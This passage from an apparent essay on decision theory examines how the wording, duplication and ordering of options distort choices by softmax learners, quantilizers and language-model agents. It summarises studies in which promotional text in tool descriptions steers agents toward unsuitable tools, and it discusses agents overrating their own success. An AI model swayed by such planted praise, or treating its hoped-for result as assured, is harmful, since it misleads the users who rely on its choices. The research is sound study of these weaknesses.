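| 100 | nearly 100% | 84% | 16% |

The last column describes perfect synonyms that always get the same score. A hundred of them are no more dangerous than one.

But an agent may score synonyms separately and get a different number each time, for example because it asks a language model to rate each wording. Ten names for a single risky act then have the same effect as ten risky acts. At least one of them will score higher than the safe option 82% of the time, and an agent that takes the highest score will then choose wrongly. If the agent recognizes that all ten names refer to one act, it can average the scores instead. The average of ten independent estimates has a standard deviation of only 0.32 and a less than 0.1% chance of exceeding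 1, so the agent will almost always choose correctly.

### Shrinking the estimates

The standard correction is to combine each estimate with a *prior*, which is what the agent would expect of such an option before estimating it. Suppose that options of this kind have an average value of μ with a standard deviation of *s*, and that the error has a standard deviation of *e*. If both are normally distributed, the corrected estimate is

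$$\mu + \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\,(\text{estimate} - \mu).$$

The correction moves every estimate towards μ, and noisier estimates move further. Suppose μ is 0 and *s* is 1. An estimate of 3 with an error of standard deviation 3 shrinks to 0.3, while an estimate of 1.5 with an error of standard deviation 0.5 shrinks only to 1.2, so the second option now ranks higher. When all the errors are the same size, shrinking doesn't change the order of the risky options, but it can change how they compare with the safe one.

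We don't need a second correction for having picked the highest estimate if the prior is right and the errors are independent. Once we know an option's own estimate, knowing that the others scored lower adds no information about it. Simulations in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) support this. With a correct prior, the shrunken estimates of selected winners were unbiased on average, while the raw estimates were too high.

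An agent with a wrong prior can still make mistakes. In the example with the safe option, if she thinks that the values of risky options have a standard deviation of 0.5, she will shrink her estimates to a fifth. A risky option then needs a raw estimate above 5 to beat the safe one, which will almost never happen even with a hundred risky options. If she thinks the standard deviation is 1, she will only halve her estimates, and she will wrongly choose a risky option 21% of the time when there are ten of them and 90% of the time when there are a hundred.

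Shrinking also assumes that the errors are random noise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case where the errors come from a model of the wrong form. The model is accurate on the whole, and the analyst checks it on separate data, but it is badly wrong about the treatment that looks best. That treatment's estimated outcome is close to the best achievable one, but its real outcome is zero. A longer list of options gives an optimizer more chances to pick one that the model is badly wrong about.

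### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured the curse in systems that work much like the agent with the safe option. A language model has an instruction for a task, such as classifying questions. In each round it writes four new versions, scores them on a small set of test items, and replaces the current version if the best new one scores higher. Hu and Tang also tested the instructions on 600 items that the system never used to choose between versions.

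After the first round, only 4 to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements, depending on the model and task. The rewrites also shared some of their error, partly because the system compared them all with the same current instruction on the same items. About half of the error variance (44 to 60%) was specific to each rewrite, so the middle column of the table above roughly applies to them. Hu and Tang's formula for the average overstatement on fresh test items includes only this part of the variance.

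When the system used 16 test items to choose, its final score was 13 to 20 percentage points above its accuracy on the unused items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. GEPA, an existing prompt optimizer, also produced scores that were too high. When it used 16 items to improve a program it had already optimized, its score rose another 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

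More careful rules for accepting a new version did not help. One rule shrank the estimates using a prior from an earlier pilot study, and it ended 2.1 points below the simple rule of keeping whatever scores higher, though the difference could be due to chance. Shrinking did improve single decisions on fresh items, but the full runs reused the same items every round, which the theory doesn't cover. Hu and Tang suggest that when the current instruction has scored well by luck, a new one has difficulty beating it on the same items. Testing the first and last versions on 64 unused items did remove the average bias from the reported gain, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

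### Rules that give each option a share

A maximizer with exact values has none of these problems. Adding a second copy of an option to a list cannot change the highest value on it, so a maximizer that would have taken the bus will still take the bus, under one name or the other. (If two options tie and she picks at random among the top entries, the number of copies does matter, but she loses nothing by it.)

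Many models of choice, and many artificial agents, don't maximize. They give every option some probability. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that each option has a positive value *v*, and that a person chooses it with a probability equal to its share of the total:

$$P(s) = \frac{v_s}{\sum_t v_t}.$$

The economist Gérard Debreu published an objection to Luce's rule the following year. In the version in *Debreu's choice model*, a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a blue bus. The bus company then adds a red bus that is otherwise identical. Luce's rule assigns each of the three options a probability of 1/3, so the chance that she drives falls from 1/2 to 1/3. But we would expect her to keep driving half the time and split the other half between the two buses.

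The usual rule in machine learning is *softmax*, which is Luce's rule with $v = e^{U/\tau}$. Here *U* is the option's utility and τ, the "temperature", sets how random the choice is. Two equally good options get 1/2 each. If one of them appears twice, its total share is

$$\frac{2e^{U/\tau}}{3e^{U/\tau}} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

In general, *n* copies of an option have the same total share as a single option with a utility of

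$$U + \tau \log n,$$

so listing an option *n* times is equivalent to paying the agent τ log *n* to choose it.

Suppose the walker at the berry shrub chooses by softmax with a temperature of 10. Eating is worth -45 to her and walking on is worth 0, so she eats about 1% of the time. Now suppose her list has ninety descriptions of eating, such as "eat a berry with the left hand" and "eat a berry while humming", each correctly scored at -45. The bonus is 10 × log 90, or about 45, which offsets the -45, so she eats half the time. None of the ninety descriptions presupposes anything about the shrub's species.

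### What counts as a duplicate

The obvious remedy is to merge duplicates before assigning probabilities. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) does this with a two-stage rule. The chooser first picks an attribute, such as "bus" or "train", with a probability proportional to its value, and then picks an option that has that attribute. If "bus" has a value of 3 and "train" a value of 2, she takes the train 40% of the time, regardless of how many colours of bus are available.

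This rule also handles options that only partly overlap. Suppose one airline flies to two cities, a second flies only to the first city and a third flies only to the other. A traveller who likes the cities equally and doesn't care about airlines picks a city, and then picks at random among the airlines that fly there. She takes the first airline 3/4 of the time when only one of the others is available, and 1/2 of the time when both are. If Luce's rule is set to match the 3/4, it gives 3/5 instead of 1/2 when all three are available. Broad and specific descriptions overlap similarly, so deleting exact copies won't always fix an agent's list of options.

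Gul and colleagues stress that attributes depend on the chooser. Two buses are duplicates if swapping one for the other does not change the probability of choosing any remaining option. Buses of different colours are not duplicates for someone who cares about colour. Someone who merges options by physical features alone may therefore merge the wrong ones.

### Redundant actions in reinforcement learning

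Reinforcement learning agents often receive a bonus for acting unpredictably, so that they keep exploring. The bonus is proportional to the *entropy* of their choices, which is highest when all actions are equally likely:

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a),$$

where π(*a*) is the probability of action *a*. For a single choice, the policy that maximizes average reward plus τ*H* is exactly softmax with temperature τ, so these agents inherit its problem with duplicates.

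*Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) shows the effect of duplicate actions in a small maze of four rooms. The agent starts in the bottom right corner and has to reach the top left within 100 steps, using the actions up, left, down and several copies of "right". As the number of copies grew, a standard algorithm called soft actor-critic stopped reaching the goal and stayed near its starting corner. The agent reached the goal when Baram and colleagues replaced the entropy of actions with the entropy of the *next state*. When actions have predictable effects, this means adding up the probabilities of all the actions that lead to the same place before taking the logarithm.

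The method trains a model to predict which action the agent took from the states before and after it. If several actions remain plausible, they probably do the same thing, so no one has to specify which actions are equivalent. On simulated robots, the method helped a good deal when rewards were rare and made little difference when they were frequent, as we would expect if duplicate actions mainly waste exploration.

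Two papers address related problems. *Where to Intervene* (2025) argues that removing actions with no effect on the reward or the next state makes value estimates more accurate. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that the entropy bonus can mislead an agent even after it has finished learning. In its example, the agent earns more entropy along the wrong branch, so soft actor-critic settles there, even though the values without the bonus correctly favour the other branch.

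More recent evidence on merging is mixed. In *Beyond Action Entropy*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a program to repair computer models of bacterial metabolism by adding and removing chemical reactions. Many sets of edits amount to the same repair because some edits do nothing. Their training method reduces each set to its essential edits and rewards variety among the results. The program found a working repair within 32 attempts for 20.1% of test models, compared with 17.9% for the same kind of training with no entropy bonus and 17.1% with an ordinary one. Merging probably explains only part of the gain, because the new method also rewarded the program for repairs that differed more from one another and for finding new successful ones.

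In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) studied eight video games in which the agent's 15 actions have only 4 to 11 distinct effects. Choosing among actions with identical effects accounted for 32 to 66% of the trained agents' entropy, so a researcher who took high entropy as a sign that an agent was still undecided would often be wrong.

Duplicates can also count against an option. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.2 to each of three actions that all move it left, and 0.4 to moving up. If it samples, it will move left 60% of the time. But if it always takes the most probable action, it will always move up, because the probability of moving left is divided among three actions. Keshari suspected that this was why agents in a game called Miner scored 5.9 when they sampled but only 0.6, worse than random play, when they took the most probable action. Merging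 the duplicates before choosing changed what the agent did on 38% of steps, but it still scored below random play, so the 
duplicates did not explain the bad results.

### Quantilizers

The mathematician and AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, which stops short of maximizing expected utility. She was concerned that an agent with a slightly wrong utility function might find an extreme action that scores very well and does great harm, such as crashing the stock market to make money. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary by the institute where she worked, describes her proposal, which she presented in 2016. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution γ over actions, which might reflect how likely a person would be to do each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks at random from that part in proportion to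 γ.

The rule limits how much harm the agent can do. Restricting the choice to a fraction *q* can multiply the probability of any action by at most 1/*q*. If *c(a)* is the hidden cost of an action, and costs are never negative, then

$$E_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,E_{\gamma}[c].$$

With *q* = 0.1, the agent's expected cost is at most ten times that of acting at random from γ.

Quantilizing also limits the optimizer's curse. Suppose all the options on a long list are equally good and the estimates of their value have independent errors with standard deviation 1. The top tenth are then overestimated by about 1.75 on average, which hardly changes as the list grows. In contrast, the average overestimate for a maximizer's choice grows from 2.5 with a hundred options to 3.9 with ten thousand.

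But the strength of the guarantee depends on γ. The simplest γ gives each entry on a list the same probability, so a plan listed under more descriptions gets a larger share. Suppose the list has a hundred plans, one of which is reckless and has the highest score. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 picks at random from the top ten, so it picks the reckless plan 10% of the time. If the reckless plan is also listed under nine other names, the list has 109 entries, and the quantilizer picks that plan about 92% of the time. The inequality still holds, but the reckless plan's share of γ has risen from 1% to about 9%, which raises the limit on how often the quantilizer can pick it from 10% to about 92%.

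Adding low-scoring plans to the list has the opposite effect. If we add 900 plans that all score worse than the original hundred, those hundred become the top tenth, and the quantilizer picks among them at random. Its chance of picking the reckless plan falls to 1%, but it is also no more likely to pick a good plan than a mediocre one.

A γ based on how often people do things avoids both problems, because giving a plan ten names only divides its probability among them. If people choose the reckless plan one time in a thousand, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 will choose it at most 1% of the time. Someone still has to decide how finely to describe what people do. People often sell shares, but they rarely sell so many at once that the market crashes. If γ contains only "sell shares", the limit on harm holds only if the agent sells them the way people usually do.

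## Language-model agents that write their own options

A quantilizer chooses from actions that someone has already written down, but a language model can write its own list. Given a request in ordinary English, it can propose several actions, score them and choose one. It therefore determines both its options and how they are described.

### Where descriptions enter the loop

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to deal with a failing test, which is a small program that checks whether part of a larger one works. The agent is a language model connected to tools for reading files, editing them and running programs. If it proposes and scores its options, it works like this:

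1. The model reads the request, the list of tools and the results of anything it has done so far.
2. It writes several candidate actions in words.
3. It gives each candidate a score.
4. The program around the model picks the candidate with the highest score.
5. The model turns that candidate into one or more *tool calls*, which are commands in a fixed format that the program carries out.
6. The results go back to the model, and the loop starts again.

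Descriptions matter in step 3, where the model scores words, and again in step 5, where it has to find commands that fit them. Suppose that a successful fix is worth 10, an edit that breaks something else is worth -10, and the agent has a 0.6 chance of getting the edit right. "Edit this function and run the tests" is then worth

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-10) = 2.$$

"Fix the failing test" may lead to the same commands, but its description entails that the edit works, so the usual formula gives it a value of 10.

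Now suppose that asking the programmer what the function is supposed to do would be worth 5, which is more than editing the function but less than "fix the failing test". The agent can choose to ask only if the model lists that option. If the model lists only "edit this function and run the tests" and "do nothing", which is worth 0, the agent will edit the function.

A phrase can also cover commands with very different risks. "Clean up the project folder" might mean deleting temporary files, which is worth 2, or deleting everything without a backup, including the programmer's notes, which is worth -100. If the model would delete everything 5% of the time, the phrase is worth 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × (-100) = -3.1. A model that scored the phrase as if it meant only deleting temporary files would give it 2.

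These calculations assume that the agent scores options by the formula for expected utility and takes each description literally, but language models may not work that way. A model may well read "fix the failing test" as "try to fix the failing test", as most people would, and lower the option's score to allow for failure. We need experiments to find out whether real agents make these mistakes.

### SayCan and the cost of failure

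SayCan, an early system of this kind, controlled a robot in an office kitchen. Its developers, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, noted in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022) that a language model asked to help with a spilled drink might suggest using a vacuum cleaner when there isn't one in the room. SayCan therefore restricts the model to a fixed list of skills that the robot has already learned, each with a short label such as "find a sponge".

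SayCan gives each skill two numbers. The language model supplies the probability that the label is the right next step for the request. A second program, trained on earlier attempts, estimates the probability that the skill will succeed from the robot's current position. SayCan then runs the skill with the highest product:

$$P(\text{label is the right next step}) \times P(\text{skill succeeds}).$$

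Using the second number improved the plans. On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, human raters judged 84% of SayCan's plans correct, compared with 67% when the system used only the language model's number. The gap was widest, at 64% to 18%, on instructions where the right plan depended on how much of the task the robot had already done, though only 11 instructions were of this kind. The robot carried out 74% of all the instructions in the mock kitchen and 60% in a real one.

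SayCan's labels are similar to Schwarz's control labels. Each one stands for a command that the robot can issue, and SayCan estimates the command's chance of success from past attempts, so "pick up the sponge" doesn't presuppose that there is a sponge. But the language model also scores the label as ordinary English. Its probability for a phrase is the product of its probabilities for the successive words, so an awkwardly worded label could lower a skill's score without changing what the skill does.

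The product also ignores the consequences of failed attempts, which was Pollock's objection to multiplying an action's value by its chance of success. Ahn and colleagues assume that a failed skill makes no progress. In training, they gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 for any failure, so a robot would get 0 whether it missed a glass or knocked it onto the floor.

Suppose the robot can fetch either a glass or a paper cup:

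| | Right next step | Succeeds | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the glass | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.420 |
| Fetch the paper cup | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.405 |

SayCan fetches the glass. Suppose that progress is worth 10, a broken glass -20 and a dropped paper cup 0. Fetching the glass is worth 0.42 × 10 - 0.3 × 20 = -1.8, and fetching the cup is worth 4.05. The product gives the right ranking if failure does no harm and all progress is equally valuable. Those assumptions may be close enough to true for a robot that fetches cans and bags of chips, but not for an agent that can delete files.

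### Tree of Thoughts and DeLLMa

The next step was to let the language model write the candidates itself. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested this on the Game of 24, where a player must make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. For example, 4, 9, 10 and 13 give (13 - 9) × (10 - 4). The model proposes several first equations, such as 13 - 9 = 4, then rates whether the remaining numbers can reach 24 as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program keeps the five best candidates and repeats the process until one number is left.

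GPT-4 solved 74% of 100 fairly hard games in this way, compared with 4% when it wrote out its reasoning in a single pass. Keeping only the best candidate at each step still raised the figure to 45%. About 60% of the single-pass attempts had already gone wrong after the first equation, which helps explain why comparing several candidates was so useful.

But descriptions of moves in the Game of 24 don't presuppose any uncertain facts, since subtracting 9 from 13 always leaves 4. The result shows that a model can usefully propose and score its own options, but it doesn't show how well the model does when its actions can fail.

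*DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for choices with uncertain outcomes. The user supplies a goal, background information and a list of actions, such as the fruits a farmer could plant. The language model lists unknown factors that could affect the result, rates how likely each possible value is, and ranks combinations of actions and states. The system then turns these rankings into utilities and picks the action with the highest expected utility. This is close to Savage's table, with the uncertain facts in the columns rather than in the descriptions of the options.

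DeLLMa picked the fruit that later earned the most in 73.3% of 120 farming problems, and the best-performing stock in 64.2% of 120 investment problems. When asked directly, OpenAI's o1-preview, a model designed to reason at length before answering, picked correctly in 33.3% of the farming problems and 35.0% of the investment problems.

These 120 farming problems provide less evidence than 120 independent problems would, because they use every possible group of two or more from the same seven fruits, with prices and harvests from the same year. The most profitable fruit is in 63 of the groups, so a method that only identifies that fruit gets more than half of the answers right.

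The model's probabilities also seem to have contributed little. In a smaller run on the farming problems, GPT-4 scored 60.0% with its own probabilities and 58.3% when the system treated every value of each factor as equally likely. The benefit may have come mostly from comparing the actions in specific situations.

DeLLMa still relies on the user to describe the actions. If the walker at the berry shrub typed "eat a blueberry" and "walk on", the model might not list the shrub's species as an unknown factor, because the first description appears to identify the species already.

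Many agents now act without having to list or score their options first. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang et al., 2025) explains that common standards for connecting models to tools show the model each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the format of its inputs. The model reads these and writes a tool call, so its options are in effect all the calls it could have written. The descriptions that influence its choice come largely from the people who supply the tools.

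### How well agents predict their own success

An agent that names its candidates by their results could still choose well if it also estimated how likely each one was to succeed and took that into account. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested this by offering models a series of nine programming contracts. A model earned $1 if it accepted a contract and solved the task, lost $1 if it accepted and failed, and got nothing if it declined. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half of them. If *p* is the chance of success, accepting is worth

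$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1,$$

so a model that is indifferent to risk should accept whenever *p* is above one half.

Every model overestimated its chance of success, even after repeatedly failing. But given these estimates, the models' decisions were approximately rational. Some learned to be more careful. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned almost nothing. The models that improved did so mainly by accepting fewer contracts, since they became only slightly better at telling which tasks they could solve.

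Coding agents are overconfident on longer tasks too. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 software problems that typically require changes to several files. One agent wrote a solution, and a second agent built on the same model reviewed it and estimated the probability that it was correct:

| Model | Average estimate | Solutions that were correct |
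|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Suppose we paid GPT-5.2-Codex on the terms of the contracts. Submitting a solution would be worth 2 × 0.73 - 1 = 0.46 dollars by its own average estimate of its chance of success, but 2 × 0.35 - 1 = -0.30 dollars at its actual success rate. If the option were "submit a correct solution", the usual formula would value it at one dollar. Presupposing success in this way differs from overconfidence because it leaves the probability of success out of the calculation rather than setting it too high.

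In one of Kaddour and colleagues' examples, a reviewer confused what an edit did with what it was for. The task was to make a library catalogue's search return a certain identifier. The solution, which failed, added the identifier to the list of fields that the search fetches. The reviewer wrote that this "should expose the identifier" and gave the solution an 85% chance of being correct. Another reviewer, told to look for bugs, noticed that a later function would leave the identifier out of the results and gave the solution a 25% chance.

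Instructions to look for bugs also made the estimates more accurate overall. The average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, the instructions lowered the estimates by about the same amount whether the solution was right or wrong. Rescaling that model's original estimates instead reduced the gap to 0.01. Rescaling doesn't change which estimate is highest, so it can't help an agent choose among candidates, but it can help the agent decide whether its best candidate is better than asking for help.

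For that, the agent needs to give higher estimates to the candidates that will work. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, reviewers who saw the finished solution scored between 0.51 and 0.58. Agents that saw only the problem scored slightly higher, between 0.53 and 0.64, although the differences could be due to chance.

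Watching the work in progress did not reliably help either. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% at three quarters, and it fell almost as much for attempts that failed as for those that succeeded. An agent that used such estimates to reconsider its options during a task would tend to abandon good and bad approaches alike. Barkan and colleagues used a different set-up, in which each model judged its own progress, and found that Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked.

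Training can improve these predictions. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at each step how confident it was that the whole attempt would succeed. The model earned more reward the closer its confidence was to the actual outcome. On recorded attempts in three simulated environments, its AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85.

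Some of this gain reflects how far along the attempt was. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the model's output scored between 0.79 and 0.86. After Hathidara removed the influence of these two factors, the trained model still scored between 0.63 and 0.81, while the untrained model scored close to chance.

When the trained agent acted in a live environment, it learned to recognize tasks that it would fail, which is useful for deciding whether to hand a task to a person. It was less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. An agent choosing from a list of candidates needs this ability, because the candidates are usually different ways of doing the same task.

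None of these three experiments directly tests the presupposed-success error. Barkan and colleagues gave models the option to "accept" a contract, which a model could do and still fail. They also asked each model for its chance of success, which may have prompted it to take failure into account.

A direct test could give the same tool calls two names, one for the intended result and one for the operation, and compare the model's scores without asking it for a probability. If the model scores the result name as if the action will succeed, the difference should be close to zero for safe actions and grow as failure becomes more likely or more harmful, according to the overstatement formula. If the difference is the same for safe and risky actions, the model probably just gives higher scores to wording that sounds successful.

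### Wording and order

There is good evidence that models are sensitive to wording of this kind. Faghih and colleagues gave models two copies of the same tool and added a sentence to one description saying that the tool was the most effective one for the purpose and that the model should call it whenever possible. Averaged over both orders of the two copies, GPT-4.1 correctly used the praised copy in 78.3% of cases and the plain copy in 10.5%. Because the two tools were identical, the experiment could not show a model choosing a worse tool.

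Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, also tested tools that differed in what they could do. The main experiments used two small models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. Adding four kinds of praise to a tool's description, such as "world-class" and claims of popularity, made the models choose it more often, by about 43 percentage points. A checkable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, had about the same effect as a single superlative.

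Wang then gave the praise to a tool that was unsuitable for the task. If the tool covered the wrong region or language, the models never chose it, however much it was praised. But if the tool was unsuitable because of a numerical limit, GPT-5.4-nano chose it 51% of the time with praise and 16% without. In one task, the agent had to handle a 300 MB file and could choose a tool with a 5 MB limit or one with a 2 GB limit. It chose the 5 MB tool 80% of the time when that tool was praised, compared with 50% when it wasn't.

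A candidate such as "upload the file with the first tool" would then describe a result that the tool cannot produce. Listing the limits in separate fields, with no sales text, raised the small model's correct choices from 49% to 88%. Most of this gain came from weakening the effect of praise, since the model chose correctly 84% of the time when it read ordinary prose without praise. Wang made the comparison between kinds of limit after seeing the data. The main results are provisional until independent raters have checked the phrases.

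The order of the list can matter even more. When both listings were identical, being first raised a tool's share by about 72 percentage points for each of the two main models Wang tested. But in an earlier exploratory experiment by Wang, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time.

Other studies found much smaller effects. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a shopping agent chose the first product in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, rising to about 65% when the products differed little. In *PerSo* (2026), 12 of 15 models chose the first of two answers between 45% and 58% of the time. *CCD-Bench* (2025) gave 17 models dilemmas with ten possible responses and found negligible effects of position, although the models still chose the first response somewhat too often. That analysis pooled all the models, which could hide opposite biases in different models.

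Wang's data suggest that the differences arise partly because order often acts as a tie-breaker. For GPT-5.4-nano, the advantage of being listed first was 72 points when the listings were identical, 47 when they were equivalent but not identical, and zero when one tool covered the wrong region or language. Breaking ties by order is harmless if the options are equally good, but harmful if the model has missed a difference that matters.

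This may happen more often with long lists. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models chose from up to 160 candidates, and most concentrated their choices heavily near the beginning of the list. Similar patterns remained when the researchers reversed the numbering, so a preference for low numbers alone doesn't explain them.

In all these experiments, the models chose from lists that someone else had prepared. An agent that writes its own list will put its first idea first. If it also favours whichever option is listed first, it will give that idea an advantage unrelated to its merits.

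### What the list leaves out

Asking a language model for more options doesn't guarantee that the best one will be among them. The system in *Flow-of-Options* (2025) prompts a model to suggest several methods for each part of a machine-learning task. This produced more varied methods, but the model still suggested Random Forest, a familiar method, too often and failed to find more novel approaches, such as ChemProp, a specialised program for chemistry problems.

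How the model produces the list also matters. Yao and colleagues generated long candidates, such as plans for a piece of writing, in separate attempts, because long outputs tend to differ from one attempt to the next. They generated short candidates, such as equations, one after another in a single reply, so that the model could use the earlier ones to avoid repeats.

A missing option can change the choice even if the agent scores the other options correctly. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) took moral dilemmas with two possible responses, added a compromise and a response that reframed the problem, and shuffled all four. People and most of the 15 models chose the compromise more often than any other response. Their choices between the original two would not have revealed this preference.

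For the agent with the failing test, asking the programmer is an option of this kind. But the participants in the four-option test were shown the compromise, while a working agent has to think of asking. An experiment's design can also rule out cautious options. Barkan and colleagues' models could decline a contract, but Wang's models had to call exactly one of two tools, so they could not first ask a question or check a limit.

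People also leave out options. *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* (Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch, 2013) points out that people deciding what to do don't try to list everything they could do, such as standing on their heads or buying seven cans of tomatoes. The actions that come to mind usually seem at least somewhat attractive already.

Writing its own options saves a language-model agent a great deal of time, but the agent may leave out a dull precaution. Checking a museum's opening hours, for example, isn't an appealing way to spend an afternoon, and it is worth considering only if you realize the museum might be closed.

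### How large an action should be

Kalis and colleagues suggest that people often work from general options to specific ones. Someone planning a holiday might first choose a cottage over a cruise and then consider which country to go to. For language-model agents, Yao and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that each candidate option should be small enough for the model to produce several good and varied ones, but large enough for it to evaluate whether each is promising. A whole book is usually too large to write coherently in one go, while a single word or part of a word is too small to evaluate.

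The rule is about what a model can write and judge, but the size of an action also affects its risk. After Ahn and colleagues added skills for using a drawer, SayCan planned all 21 test requests correctly, including one to restock the drawer with drinks. The robot completed only 33% of them, because it made mistakes while carrying out the movements. The chance that something goes wrong grows with the number of steps, as it did with the ten presupposed facts that were each 95% likely. If five independent steps each succeeded 80% of the time, all five would succeed only about 33% of the time. An agent that treated the whole task as one action would have to estimate the 33% directly, and the description "restock the drawer" doesn't show how many steps could fail.

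Some tools also cover a wider range of actions than others. A tool that runs any command on a computer can display a file or delete it, so a single score for "use the command line" covers actions with very different risks. To have agents judge a problem before anyone had worked on it, Kaddour and colleagues let them read and search files but blocked them from changing files or running code. Under those restrictions, an agent can safely choose "use the command line" without first deciding on the exact command, because dangerous commands are unavailable.

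Dividing a tool into smaller ones lets the agent score safe and dangerous uses separately. It also makes the list of options longer, which, by the reasoning behind the optimizer's curse, gives the agent more chances to pick one it has overrated. Both conclusions come from decision theory. The experiments by Faghih and colleagues and by Wang changed the descriptions and order of listed tools, so they don't show whether an agent would do better with one broad tool or ten narrow ones.

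## Methods for choosing a description

A programmer who divides a broad tool into narrow ones is choosing how an agent will describe its options. An agent that writes its own list makes this choice for itself. The cases so far suggest a procedure for making it:

1. Remove from each option whatever the agent cannot settle by choosing.
2. Treat the removed facts as states of the world, and give each state a probability.
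3. Check that acts with different values still have different descriptions.
4. Add options that would gather information.
5. Add detail until more of it would not change the choice.

The agent has to remove the facts it cannot settle before it adds detail, as in the example of the walker at the shrub.

### Restoring a database

Suppose an agent manages a company's database, which has started to return wrong records. The agent can run a script that replaces the data with last night's backup. A successful restore is worth 100, and a failed one is worth -300 because it destroys recent data that someone could have repaired. The agent thinks a restore has a 0.7 chance of success. It can also ask a person for help, which is worth 20 after allowing for the delay and the chance that nobody answers.

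The agent's first list has "restore the database successfully" at 100 and "ask a person" at 20. To find facts that it cannot settle, it can ask whether exactly the same command could leave a description false. The backup might be damaged, so the same command could fail to restore anything. Schwarz's control constraint rules out the description for the same reason. The agent should replace it with "run the restore script" and put the uncertainty into the columns:

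| | Restore would work (0.7) | Restore would fail (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the restore script | 100 | -300 |
| Ask a person | 20 | 20 |

Running the script is worth

$$0.7 \times 100 + 0.3 \times (-300) = -20,$$

so asking is better. The word "successfully" had added 0.3 × 400 = 120 to the score.

*Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse*, citing Joyce, gives a useful test for the columns. The agent should know which outcome each act has in each state, and if it doesn't, it has divided up the problem wrongly. Columns for "the backup is good" and "the backup is damaged" would fail this test if a full disk could also stop the restore.

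"Run the restore script" isn't a perfectly safe description either, since the script might be missing. But if there were a 1% chance of that and it did no harm, the value would change only from -20 to -19.8, and the agent would still ask.

A vaguer description, such as "use the backup", would cover both overwriting the live database and loading the backup onto a spare machine, where a failure does no damage. These acts need separate entries. Loading it onto a spare machine also tests the backup.

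Suppose that a test costs 10 and reveals whether the restore would work. The agent can then restore if the backup passes and ask a person if it doesn't, which is worth

$$0.7 \times 100 + 0.3 \times 20 - 10 = 66.$$

This is the best plan, but an agent may not list a precaution as dull as testing a backup. *Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement* (Poh and Horvitz, 2013; first presented in 1993) describes a similar oversight. A host is deciding whether to hold a party indoors or outdoors. With more thought, he may realize that he could also use the porch or rent a tent. He would have no reason to do either if he knew what the weather would be.

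The description also has to include the test. "Restore if the backup is good, and otherwise ask" would be worth 76, but the agent can't follow this policy without a test. Its best option without one is worth 20, so it should be willing to give up as much as 56 for a test.

The figure of 66 assumes that the agent never runs the script on a damaged backup. The test might miss some damaged backups, or the agent might run the script despite a bad result. If the agent runs the script on a fraction *m* of the damaged backups, the plan is worth 66 - 96*m*, so testing still beats asking as long as *m* is below about 48%. If the agent always ignored the result, the plan would be worth -30, which is the value of running the script minus the cost of the test.

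### Small worlds

The last step of the procedure requires a table that includes every relevant detail. People instead have to solve smaller versions of Savage's "grand world" problem, called small worlds, and they need some reason to think the missing details wouldn't change the answer.

Joyce (2009), in *Evidential Decision Theory*, a chapter of a book first published in 1999, credits Jeffrey's theory with "a neat solution to the problem of small worlds". In this theory, the value of a broad proposition is a weighted average of the values of its more detailed versions, as in the earlier example of "*A* or *B*".

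Suppose half of all failed restores stop with an error, worth -100, and the other half destroy data, worth -500. Splitting the failure column in two leaves the value of running the script at 70 - 15 - 75 = -20, because -300 was already the correct average.

But people's rough values often aren't correct averages. In Poh and Horvitz's example, a host thinks that rain has a probability of 0.4. He gives an outdoor party a utility of 1 in sunshine and 0 in rain, and an indoor party 0.57 in sunshine and 0.67 in rain. The indoor party then has the higher expected utility, 0.61 to 0.60. When he divides rain into equally likely drizzle and downpour, he realizes that an outdoor party in drizzle would be worth 0.10. This raises the outdoor party's expected utility to 0.62, so it is now the better choice. His original 0 was the value of an outdoor party in a downpour, which he had applied to all rain.

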